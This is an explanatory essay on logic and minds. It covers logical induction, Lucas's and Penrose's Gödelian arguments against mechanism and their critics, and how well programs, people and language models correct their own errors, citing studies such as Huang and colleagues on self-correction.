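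Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. For example, if it expects that next month it will price a sentence at either 90 or 30 cents, with equal probability, it should price the sentence at about 60 cents today. Their self-trust theorem is roughly that if the inductor learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above p, it would now give the sentence a probability of at least about p. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of trust, which is based on probability rather than proof.

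The self-trust theorem allows for paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly if the inductor's price for it next month is below 50 cents. Conditional on that price being exactly 50 cents, the inductor gives the sentence a probability near 0, because the sentence would be false. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, it gives a probability of about one half. The theorem therefore uses conditions that apply gradually around the threshold instead of switching on at an exact value.

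These guarantees apply in the long run, to sequences of sentences that a fast program can write down. They don't limit how wrong the price of a particular sentence can be on a particular day. The self-trust theorem also doesn't guarantee that the later beliefs are true.

The probabilities that a logical inductor assigns to claims about Peano arithmetic have a similar limit. Its probability on day n that no proof of a contradiction has 2ⁿ or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows, and the same holds for any other computable bound on length. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no bound on proof length, does not approach 1.

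Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing time and has only poor bounds on how fast its prices improve. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

### What self-reference contributes

We can test how much an agent's reasoning about itself contributes by looking at cases without it. Neither the mixture that Filan and colleagues studied nor a fair coin contains a model of itself. The mixture's advantage comes entirely from the limit on the world's computing time, and the coin's comes entirely from the secrecy of the toss.

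A calibrated forecaster needs to keep track of its past errors. If it ignored them and tossed a coin between 40% and 50% every day, it would be badly wrong in a place where it always rains. But a deterministic forecaster that tracks its errors still fails in the rain example. A forecaster can avoid that failure by using its past errors to decide which forecasts to choose between, then tossing a secret coin to pick one.

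Self-reference is more useful with a reflective oracle. Agents need to be able to ask about programs that use the same oracle to have consistent beliefs about each other, and the reflective mixture needs its own forecasts to learn the rule for the even digits. But this ability comes from the oracle, which no program can compute. The oracle also has to randomise. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* notes that with any deterministic oracle, the best mixture is again too hard to compute using that oracle.

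Logical induction comes closest to the original hope, because an ordinary program forms beliefs about its own beliefs and learns to trust them. It can do this because it is held to a lower standard, under which it succeeds on the sentence about its own price by approaching 80 cents, whether or not the sentence is true.

The errors can return if we keep the self-reference but restore Putnam's conditions. Suppose a logical inductor, or any other program that models itself, must predict each digit by a deadline, in a world that can run the program in time and has access to the results of any coin tosses it makes. That world can then generate digits that contradict every prediction, including those the program revised after examining itself.

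## Does Gödel's theorem show that human minds exceed every machine?

Gödel's first theorem does not show that human minds exceed every machine. The theorem implies that a consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. But a person can conclude that the sentence is true only after establishing that the machine is consistent, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people can always do this. Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either minds exceed every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve.

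### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to refute mechanism. His argument has five steps:

1. Someone claims that a particular machine M is equivalent to a human mind.
2. M follows definite rules, so the arithmetical sentences it produces as true are the theorems of a formal system S.
3. M can do simple arithmetic, since minds can. If S is consistent, it therefore has a Gödel sentence G that M cannot produce.
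4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
5. The mind can do something that M cannot, so the two are not equivalent.

Step 4 needs knowledge of the machine's consistency. Gödel's proof establishes only that if S is consistent, then G is true.

Lucas described a game in which the mechanist first names a machine, and Lucas answers with a sentence it can't produce. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine, or even a rule for generating Gödel sentences, Lucas answers with another sentence that the new machine can't produce. He did not claim that minds are better than machines overall.

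The game also leaves out limits on time and memory. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that a person produces only finitely many sentences in a lifetime, so a program could store them all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could still do.

### How do we know that the machine is consistent?

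Turing's trick for building consistency axioms shows that Lucas's argument assumes its conclusion. For any program p, the trick gives a machine Mₚ that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and adds "0 = 1" if p ever halts. Mₚ is therefore consistent exactly when p never halts. Anyone who could see that the Gödel sentence is true for every consistent machine of this kind could recognise every program that never halts. No program can do that, so crediting people with this ability assumes that they exceed every machine.

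Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, makes the same point more generally by proving that no program can list all the consistent machines. Even finding out whether a single system is consistent can be very hard. For decades, nobody knew whether New Foundations, a set theory proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine, was consistent, although anyone could write out its Gödel sentence.

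Putnam raised the consistency objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Suppose the machine corresponds to a system T with Gödel sentence U. A person can see that if T is consistent, then U is true. But this doesn't let the person conclude that U is true unless they also know that T is consistent, and T might be consistent without anyone knowing it. T can also prove that if it is consistent, then U is true, so the person has shown nothing so far that the machine can't prove.

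Lucas's *Satan stultified*, a 1968 reply republished in 2003, argues that anyone who claims a machine is equivalent to a mind must grant the missing premise that the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence and people don't assert every sentence. Lucas can then assert U. He also proposed asking the mechanist whether the machine can prove U. If the answer is yes, the machine is inconsistent and can't be a model of a mind. If the answer is no, there is a sentence the machine can't prove, so it is consistent and U is true.

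This reply doesn't give Lucas the knowledge he needs. If the mechanist is mistaken about the machine's consistency, U is false, and Lucas has asserted a falsehood. If Lucas asserts U only on the assumption that the machine is consistent, the machine can do that too. The mechanist may also not know whether the machine proves U. As Krajewski points out, a program could ask the mechanist Lucas's question and, whichever answer it got, draw the same conclusion Lucas would.

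A mechanist can also hold that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas answered that people withdraw contradictions when they notice them, but resolving to be consistent does not prove that one is.

### A machine that can't identify itself

Benacerraf's *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf from 1967 that a journal republished in 2003, asks what Gödel's theorems do imply about minds. It derives a contradiction from three assumptions about a person and a machine W:

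- The person can prove that W's output includes basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that she can prove everything W outputs.
- W can output everything the person can prove.

The derivation assumes, as Lucas does, that the person proves only truths. Everything she can prove is therefore consistent, and she can prove this by the same reasoning. She can also prove that W outputs only things she can prove, so she can prove that W is consistent. But W can output whatever she can prove, so it outputs a statement of its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, W is then inconsistent, which is impossible because all its output is true.

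Lucas would reject the third assumption, which expresses mechanism. Benacerraf points out that we could equally reject one of the others. The person may be a machine whose program is too complex for her to discover. If someone gave her a machine in a sealed box, she could not write down its Gödel sentence without knowing its program. Benacerraf concludes that if he is a machine, his nature prevents him from following the old command to know himself.

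A machine can have a complete description of itself, because Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can obtain its own text. But the machine can't also have a proof that everything that program outputs is true.

A mechanist can claim that a person is some machine without saying which one. Lucas argued that this claim is too empty to worry about. But it isn't empty, because evidence about brains could support it, just as a detective can have good evidence that someone in a building committed a crime without being able to say who. Lucas also found the claim close to contradictory, because he thought that for each particular machine there is an argument that the person is not that machine. Such an argument exists only for machines whose consistency someone has established.

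### Lucas arithmetic and accusations

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis tried to state exactly what Lucas would have to be able to do. He defined a set of sentences called Lucas arithmetic, which contains the Peano axioms and everything that follows logically from its own members. Whenever all of a machine's output belongs to Lucas arithmetic, so does a sentence stating that this output is consistent. If the Peano axioms are true, then all of Lucas arithmetic is true and no machine can produce exactly this set, because the set would then contain a sentence stating that the machine's own output is consistent.

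If Lucas could produce all of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine. Lucas's *Lucas against Mechanism*, a reply from 1970, summarises the objection: there is no reason to believe that he can always verify that a sentence belongs to Lucas arithmetic, because he might have to check infinitely many outputs to apply the rule about consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answers that he needs only one relevant sentence for each machine, not the whole collection. But if Lucas is a machine, the relevant sentence is the one about his own output, and he has given no reason to think he can verify it.

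Lewis returned to the argument in 1979 and distinguished what Lucas ordinarily produces from what he produces when someone accuses him of being a particular machine. The accusation is input, and a machine's output can depend on its input too. For example, suppose a program ordinarily lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, but when someone accuses it of being machine N, it also outputs the Gödel sentence for N's ordinary output. When accused of being itself, it outputs a sentence that it would never ordinarily produce. If Lucas's reasoning were valid, this program would not be equivalent to itself.

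### A sentence that Lucas can't assert

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), the philosopher C. H. Whiteley wrote that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can assert it consistently.

Defenders of Lucas have answered that he can see why he can't assert the sentence without contradicting himself, and so recognise that it is true. But he still can't consistently assert it. Unlike a Gödel sentence, which is an ordinary statement about numbers, this sentence may not be definitely true or false. Still, it shows that being unable to assert a sentence that others can assert is not a sign of being a machine.

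### No program can win the game

Krajewski asks whether some other method could succeed where Lucas's fails. The method need not use Gödel sentences, and its answers need not even be true. It only has to do two things:

- It is computable, so a program can work out the answer from the text of the machine.
- It answers every consistent machine with a sentence that the machine does not produce.

Krajewski applies another diagonal argument to such a method and proves that its answers are inconsistent with each other. Let A be the set of all its answers. A program can list A by applying the method to every machine in rotation, so some machine M produces exactly the sentences in A. If A were consistent, the method would have to answer M with a sentence outside A. But all its answers are in A, so A is inconsistent.

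Lucas's method goes wrong on inconsistent machines, such as Mₚ when p halts. It must answer at least one of them, and the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent machine is false. A variant of the theorem covers methods that need to answer only sound machines, meaning those whose arithmetical output is all true. It shows that any such method also gives at least one false answer.

Krajewski describes this as a proof of Lucas's own inconsistency, which is right only if Lucas answers by a computable method. An opponent of mechanism can deny that Lucas's method is computable. Krajewski replies that this denial assumes the conclusion, since a person with an uncomputable method already exceeds every machine. A person could also stay consistent by answering only machines known to be consistent, but would then have no reply to the others.

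### Penrose's 1989 argument

Penrose's first version, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), resembles Lucas's but starts from the halting problem. Suppose that a program A captures all the methods by which mathematicians establish that programs never halt. Given the text of a program p, A halts only if p runs forever on its own text. If A halted on its own text, it would also have to run forever on it, which is a contradiction, so A never halts on its own text. We have just established this, but A cannot, because it would have to halt to do so.

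The reasoning assumes that A is correct. If A sometimes halts when it should not, it may well halt on its own text. So the argument again works only if a person knows that the machine is reliable.

Penrose considered whether mathematicians might follow an algorithm too complicated for anyone to verify. He replied that this "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", because mathematicians build their proofs from simple and obvious steps. But the program that produces a mathematician's behaviour need not resemble the rules in her textbooks. He also thought it improbable that natural selection could produce such an algorithm, since the slightest mutation would tend to make it useless. As Krajewski notes, Penrose needed to show that such an algorithm is logically impossible, not just that it is unlikely to have evolved.

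*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) treats three possibilities separately: people might know the formal system that matches their mathematical ability and know that it matches, know the system but not that it matches, or not know the system. Putnam objected in 1995 that Penrose had missed the case in which people have the complete text of the program but can't understand it well enough to judge whether it is consistent.

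The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in the book the same year. For example, Penrose stated that if a system F is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the axiom "F is consistent". Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a counterexample. This system is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, but it proves its own inconsistency, so adding the statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction.

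Penrose accepted some of the corrections and said that the argument did not need one of the notions Feferman criticised. Krajewski agrees that the mistakes can be repaired. Feferman thought that mathematicians work by insight and trial and error rather than by mechanically searching through proofs. But a program can also use trial and error, so this does not settle whether a program could reproduce mathematicians' results.

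### Penrose's 1994 argument: "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers drew out in 1995. It does not require anyone to inspect a machine and find it consistent. A mathematician instead relies on confidence in her own reasoning:

1. She supposes that a formal system F captures everything she can know. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound. On the supposition, F is therefore sound.
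3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the supposition, the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. She concludes, on the supposition, that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. F captures her reasoning, so F′ can prove that sentence as well. But F′ is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it can't.
6. The supposition is false. Since F could be any formal system, no formal system captures what she can know.

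As an argument about what she knows, this shows at most that she can't know she is F, though she might still be F. Penrose replied in 1996 that she only needs to suppose she is F, because she can know unconditionally that if she is F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If she is F, then F must prove this conditional, and F′ can use its extra axiom to prove its own Gödel sentence.

Chalmers's more serious objection is that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction without any assumption about machines. An appendix to Benacerraf's paper contains a similar paradox. Let N be the sentence "I cannot know N". If the mathematician knew N, it would be true, so she could not know it. She therefore cannot know N. But that is N, so she has proved N and therefore knows it.

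A contradiction that follows from her belief in her own soundness is not evidence against her being F. Chalmers suggested that people may be sound without being able to know it beyond all doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Daryl McCullough's objection that the argument has little force for anyone who accepts that their reasoning might be unsound. Penrose replied that he claimed soundness only for what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true, not for everything they publish.

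He also argued that the paradox disappears if the mathematician claims soundness only for arithmetical sentences of the form "program p never halts". Krajewski replies that the argument then reaches a contradiction only if she knows that F is sound. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, but she doesn't know that she is F. She can conclude only that if she is F, then F's Gödel sentence is true, which doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

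Penrose then proposed that consciousness depends on uncomputable quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers pointed out that readers who reject the Gödelian argument have little other reason to accept that physics is uncomputable. He added that it is no easier to see why quantum processes should give rise to experience than why computation should.

### Gödel's disjunction

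Gödel gave his own view in a lecture on 26 December 1951, which remained unpublished until 1995, according to *The Ethics of Logic*. Let H be the set of all arithmetical sentences that people could ever prove, ignoring limits of time and memory, and assume that they are all true. There are two possibilities:

- No program lists H. In Gödel's words, the human mind then "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine".
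- Some program lists H. The Gödel sentence for H is then true but not in H. Its negation is false, so that is not in H either. People can therefore never prove or refute this sentence by any means.

The unsolvable problem in the second case would be whether a certain equation has whole-number solutions. Both halves of the disjunction could also be true, with no program listing H and some problems still beyond human proof.

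Gödel believed that people can in principle solve every mathematical problem, and so that minds exceed machines. But he recognised that his theorem did not prove this. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist. People might even discover it empirically, he said, but they could never prove that it was equivalent or that all its theorems were correct.

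The disjunction depends on H being a definite set. Real people disagree, forget and die, and it is not obvious what they "could ever prove" if they didn't. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro concluded that no plausible version of mechanism is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to refute.

### What a machine can know about itself

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt studied the question with axioms for an ideal knower. The knower knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic and everything that follows logically from what it knows. Whatever it knows is true, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. It also knows that these principles hold. Call the knower a machine if some program lists exactly what it knows. The axioms have different consequences for three claims it might make:

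| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| I am a machine | Yes |
| I know that I am a machine | Yes |
| I know which machine I am | No |

Reinhardt proved the results in the first and last rows and conjectured the middle one, which Timothy Carlson proved in 2000. The claim in the last row fails for the reason Benacerraf gave. A knower that could identify its program, and knew that everything it knows is true, would know that the program's output is consistent. The program would then have to list a statement of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

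Carlson's theorem also answers Lucas's charge that it is nearly contradictory to believe you are a machine without being able to say which one. It shows that a machine can consistently know that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true.

These systems avoid the paradox of the sentence N by limiting how the knower can talk about knowledge. "I know that" can go in front of a sentence, as "it is not the case that" can, but it is not a property of the sentence's code number, so the diagonal construction can't produce a sentence about whether the knower knows that same sentence.

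The axioms do not prove mechanism either, because they also hold for an imaginary knower who knows every truth, and no program lists all the truths of arithmetic.

Krajewski reports that the philosopher Peter Koellner, in papers from 2016 and 2018, proved Gödel's disjunction in a natural system of this kind and showed that exact counterparts of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail. Penrose's 1994 argument needs more than Reinhardt's axioms, because "I am F" is a claim about everything the mathematician knows, including what she knows about her own knowledge. Koellner therefore examined that argument using notions of truth and knowledge that can apply to sentences about truth and knowledge, and found that it fails there too.

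### The strongest case against mechanism

Some opponents of mechanism have argued from theorems other than Gödel's. In *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Kashtan (2020) raises two objections to the Gödelian argument and sketches an alternative based on Tarski's theorem that the language of arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Lucas had hinted at this approach in 1968, when he wrote that he could recognise particular truths but could not give a rule that covered every case.

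Tarski's theorem could separate people from machines only if people had a concept of truth that covers every sentence of their own language. But with such a concept, a person can form the sentence "this sentence is not true", which is true exactly if it isn't. People can avoid this contradiction by restricting the concept, and so can programs. For example, set theory can define truth for arithmetic, and a program can list the theorems of set theory. These include the theorems that the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic is true and that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove it.

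The best defence of Penrose may be to make explicit the premise he relied on. Krajewski identifies it as the view that any system covering our knowledge of numbers must resemble the mathematics we know, with evident axioms and correct rules. Anyone shown such a system could in principle understand it, see that it is consistent, and so see that its Gödel sentence is true. Given this premise, Gödel's theorem implies that no machine matches the human mind. Krajewski calls the view natural for a mathematician, since a theory that nobody could understand would hardly count as mathematics.

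The premise is plausible for theories that people write down and use in proofs. But mechanism concerns whatever program would reproduce people's mathematical output, and that program might have no axioms that anyone would recognise. Krajewski imagines a civilisation of robots on the Moon that evolves over many generations until it produces Luke, a robot whose mathematical ability equals Lucas's. Nobody designed Luke, and his program is too intricate for anyone to understand. Lucas can say that Luke's Gödel sentence is true if Luke is consistent, and Luke can say the same about Lucas, but Lucas can't establish that Luke is consistent.

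## Does the human ability to correct mistakes set people apart from machines?

The ability to correct mistakes does not set people apart from machines, because a program can also notice a contradiction, withdraw an axiom and continue. People might correct themselves in some way that no program could reproduce, but nobody has shown that they do, and such a method would not necessarily be reliable.

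### Lucas on contradictions

Lucas's argument fails if people are inconsistent machines, because an inconsistent machine can prove even its own Gödel sentence. People do contradict themselves, but Lucas replied that their inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. He thought an inconsistent machine would assert both sides of a contradiction without retracting either, and would assert anything else too.

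Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, describes a colleague who once said that 91 (7 × 13) is a prime and then said that it isn't. The first statement implies that 91 or 4 is a prime. Together with the second, this implies that 4 is a prime. Nobody expects the colleague to believe that, but a program with the same two statements in its memory need not draw the conclusion either. It might never combine them. It might also use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions such logics as a reply to Lucas. So an agent that refuses to assert just anything could still be an inconsistent machine.

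Contradictions can also stay hidden for a long time. Charlesworth quotes the logician Martin Davis, who listed Frege, Curry, Church, Quine and Rosser as great logicians whose proposed systems turned out to be inconsistent. Lucas accepted that even simple arithmetic might conceivably contain a contradiction. He wrote that people would then reformulate it, or abandon "the whole of thought" if no consistent version existed. People may well react that way, but their willingness to repair a system doesn't show that it is consistent.

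### Penrose's ideal standard

Penrose (1996), replying to critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, accepted that mathematicians often make errors. He argued that these errors can be corrected because there is an impersonal standard to measure them against, and that mathematicians, given enough time, can normally tell whether an argument meets it. His claim that understanding goes beyond computation was about this ideal of what people could in principle prove. He asked how mathematicians could have access to that ideal if they were only programs.

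But a program can approach an uncomputable standard. The revising procedure for the halting problem eventually corrects every error it makes, although no program decides halting. Mathematicians who approach an uncomputable ideal could therefore be programs. Penrose agreed that this might seem "not unreasonable", but thought it did not explain how people perceive the ideas behind a proof.

The critic Drew McDermott raised the case of Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. Percy Heawood found a flaw in it eleven years later. Penrose answered that the error was correctable and that Kempe's work supplied an important part of the successful proof of 1976. He is right about both, but many competent mathematicians had accepted Kempe's proof as sound until Heawood found the flaw. Penrose claimed soundness only for what mathematicians regard as unassailable.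 If "unassailable" means that no error will ever be found, nobody can be sure today which claims qualify.

He also argued that mathematicians can't be programs, even if they make errors. He considered a finite set of claims made by imaginary mathematical robots, and asked what "conspiracy" could prevent a computable procedure from weeding out all the errors in it. A program with the complete list of errors built in would remove them all. But the robots could fail to recognize such a program without any conspiracy, because they would have to know that its list is complete, which is much like knowing that a formal system is consistent.

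Penrose warned that all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But a contradiction in a remote part of mathematics wouldn't necessarily have that effect. Frege's system was inconsistent, yet its failure didn't affect everyday arithmetic.

### Turing's fallible machine

Turing questioned the demand for infallibility long before this debate. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), he considered the objection that a machine must sometimes fail to decide whether a formula is provable, whereas a mathematician would search for new methods until one worked. He asked for "fair play" for the machine, because we give mathematicians another chance when they blunder while trying new methods. A machine could also answer every time and sometimes be wrong. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent",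 and that the theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

His report *Intelligent Machinery*, written the following year, illustrates this with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. A teacher asked for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, and Gauss at once wrote down 483, presumably because he had noticed that the numbers go up in equal steps and used the formula for such sums. Turing then imagined a later exercise, 23 + 34 + 45 + ... + 199, in which the numbers go up in steps of 11 except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might use the formula that had made him quick the first time and get 1,887, when the correct sum is 1,888. A slower pupil who added the numbers one by one would probably get it right.

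In 1950 Turing added that when we catch a machine in a mistake, we score a "petty triumph" over that machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas replied that he needed only one difference between a mind and any given machine. But he found the difference by looking for a true sentence that the machine can't assert. A machine that is allowed to make mistakes can assert its own Gödel sentence, or any other sentence, so he would need a different test for such a machine.

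Turing's point doesn't weaken Putnam's theorem, which never assumed that the learner is infallible.

### Can a program do the correcting?

Lucas thought that "a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Goedel's results". He considered rules that would stop a machine from asserting a contradiction, such as rejecting whichever of two conflicting sentences has the longer proof. He objected that such a machine would apply a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse to on another, just to avoid a contradiction. He wrote that people reject a faulty axiom altogether or look for a better one.

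That is a fair criticism of the rule about longer proofs, but programs can also do what Lucas says people do. Magari's dialectical systems withdraw axioms that lead to contradictions, and later versions replace those axioms with improved ones.

Lucas also discussed a proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers, in which a machine sometimes adopts an unproved sentence as an axiom and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas pointed out that the machine might adopt the negation of a Gödel sentence. The negation is false but never leads to a contradiction, so the machine would never drop it.

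A simple rule avoids this. Take sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for each number. The machine accepts every such sentence at once, tests it on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraws it if it finds a counterexample. Three examples, put into this form by coding several numbers as one, show how it works:

| Sentence | First answer | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's last theorem | true | never withdrawn |
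| No fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers | true | withdrawn, because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ |
| The Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic | true | never withdrawn |

In the end, this machine accepts exactly the true sentences of this form. They include the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system, so Lucas can't find a true Gödel sentence that the machine fails to accept.

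However, Jeroslow's theorem implies that a consistent self-correcting reasoner that knows Peano arithmetic and settles on all the consequences of its beliefs misses some true sentence of this form. No computable method can name such a sentence for every such reasoner, though Lucas might hope to name it, since he wrote that we can use Gödel's method on such a system "as on any other". Given any computable method, we can write a reasoner that starts from Peano arithmetic, obtains its own program text and works out which sentence the method would name for it. The reasoner adds that sentence to its axioms and drops it if a counterexample turns up.

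- If the sentence is true, the reasoner keeps it, so the sentence isn't missing.
- If the sentence is false, the method has named a falsehood.

Lucas could instead use a more complicated sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner does not end up accepting it. This works against every reasoner whose final beliefs are all true. But before Lucas can assert the sentence, he has to know that those beliefs are all true, which requires more than knowing they are consistent.

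He could object that the machine in the table gives answers without justification. It accepts any sentence, true or false, until it finds a counterexample, and it can never rule out finding one later. This differs from having a proof. But if only justified answers count, people also have to justify their belief that a system is consistent before they can assert its Gödel sentence.

Lucas thought that a mind can reasonably assert its own consistency, partly because it can resolve to give up one side of any contradiction. A program can reason similarly. Suppose it checks a list of axioms and finally keeps each one only if it is consistent with those already kept. Peano arithmetic proves that the axioms the program finally keeps are consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many of them, and the program would not have kept the last of these. Feferman published a result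 of this kind in 1960. It doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because Peano arithmetic can't prove which axioms the program will keep. If it could prove that the program keeps all of Peano's axioms, it could prove its own consistency. People who resolve to be consistent are in a similar position, since the resolution doesn't tell them which of their present beliefs will survive.

Lucas's last argument is that a machine can't take its own performance into account "without thereby becoming a different machine", the old one with a new part added, while a conscious mind can do so without an extra part. But a programmer can build in self-criticism from the start, and the program then revises its answers without becoming a different program.

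### Theorems that allow for mistakes

Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford criticised the Gödelian arguments in 1998, and Charlesworth (2014) summarises their conclusions in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that an intelligent agent could plausibly be unsound or even inconsistent, so an argument that assumes infallibility may not apply to it. They also concluded that the Gödelian arguments rely on an informal idea of the method mathematicians use to decide problems correctly, and then apply that method to questions about itself, which can lead to the same kind of incoherence as the sentence "this sentence is false".

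Charlesworth's own theorem drops the assumption that the agent is infallible. Roughly, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliably a program solves halting problems, it can also correctly deduce that the program lacks some of the agent's ability to solve them. To correctly deduce something here means to prove it in a suitable formal system. The agent may make any number of mistakes elsewhere.

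Penrose's 1989 halting argument suggests why this is so. Once a person has correctly proved that program S never gives a wrong answer about halting, she can use the argument to solve a halting problem that S can't. She can do this even if she holds an unrelated false belief, such as that 91 is prime.

If S can solve every halting problem that she can, then she can't prove the required facts about S, because proving them would let her solve a problem that S can't. The theorem covers people, programs and teams of both. Charlesworth combines it with a demanding criterion of understanding from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and concludes that no agent can fully comprehend itself in a strict, deductive sense.

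His later paper generalises Gödel's disjunction in the same framework. Gödel had to assume that human mathematical reasoning is perfectly consistent. Charlesworth drops that assumption and proves that, for any agent, either no program can accurately simulate its mathematical reasoning or there is a particular truth of arithmetic that it can't master. Like Gödel's version, this leaves open which of the two holds for people. Making mistakes therefore doesn't let an agent escape these limits, and the limits don't separate people from programs.

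### Do language models need human correction?

A newer version of the claim concerns language models. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) cites a theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli that no model can prevent all its own hallucinations. He concludes from this that models need external aids, such as retrieval, guardrails (checks that restrict what a system may output) and direct human intervention.

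The theorem doesn't show that people can do what the model can't. A guardrail that runs as a fixed program doesn't remove the limit, and neither does a fixed search program. A person could remove it only by correcting every remaining error in every computable world, and the theorem gives no reason to think anyone can.

Moser and colleagues are more careful, calling the exemption of human reviewers from their theorems about gates "a design lesson rather than a loophole". But the exemption doesn't cover every reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves an update exactly when it passes a hundred listed tests within a time limit. A program can run the same tests, so the theorems apply to her and there is an update that she misjudges.

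In general, whether a person who corrects a model can escape the diagonal limits depends on whether she is computable. If a program could reproduce everything she does from the information she receives, she and the model together are one computable learner. There is then some computable world in which every final prediction they make is wrong, including the ones she corrected.

If no program could reproduce what the reviewer does, Putnam's theorem doesn't apply to the pair, but we still don't know how often she is right. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each verdict forever would almost certainly produce a series that no program can compute, and about half of her yes-or-no verdicts would be wrong. Even a perfectly reliable source of uncomputable answers might not help, since only some oracles let a learner identify every computable function.

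The pair would also have its own hard case, by the relativized diagonal argument, in a world that can use the person's answers as an oracle. Penrose himself noted in 1996 that diagonal arguments apply to systems with oracles as well as to programs.

An ordinary program might not be able to produce this hard case. A person with the right uncomputable ability could therefore, in principle, help a model succeed in every computable world. But no record of her corrections could prove that she has it, because a program could store any finite record.

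A second checker, whether a person or a program, is still useful in practice because it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a first checker corrects 80 of the errors. A second checker, working alone, would also correct 80% of the errors, and neither checker makes a correct answer wrong. When both are used, about 4 errors remain if the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, but all 20 remain if both always miss the same errors.

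A checker can also have information that the system it checks lacks. A model that summarises a patient's file cannot discover by rereading the file that someone entered a plausible but wrong weight. A nurse can find the error by weighing the patient, and so could a program connected to the scales.

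## How well do AI systems and people correct their own errors in practice?

Language models correct many of their own errors when an answer is easy to check, but often fail when they have to judge their own reasoning. Both models and people do better with a reliable outside check, such as a program that verifies every step of a proof. The theorems concern worst cases, so they don't predict these results.

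Experiments have to separate three kinds of correction:

- Without new information: the model rereads its answer and decides whether to change it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.
- With tools or tests: the model runs code, looks something up or submits its work to a checking program.
- By another agent: a second model or a person reviews the answer.

### Early failures

A second look can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a model first answers a share a of the questions correctly. It then fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The new accuracy is

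a + (1 − a)f − as

A model that starts at 95% accuracy, fixes half of its errors and spoils only 3% of its right answers ends up at 94.65%. For a given rate of fixing errors, the more accurate a model is at first, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil without becoming less accurate overall.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of the time were not careful enough. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 school mathematics problems and 1,221 multiple-choice questions about common sense. GPT-4 answered a random sample of 200 from each. These are the percentages of correct answers:

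| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-4's score in mathematics rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Learning that an answer is wrong is also a strong hint in a multiple-choice test. With five options, random guessing is right 20% of the time, but this rises to 60% after two revisions if the guesser tries a new option each time they are told they are wrong.

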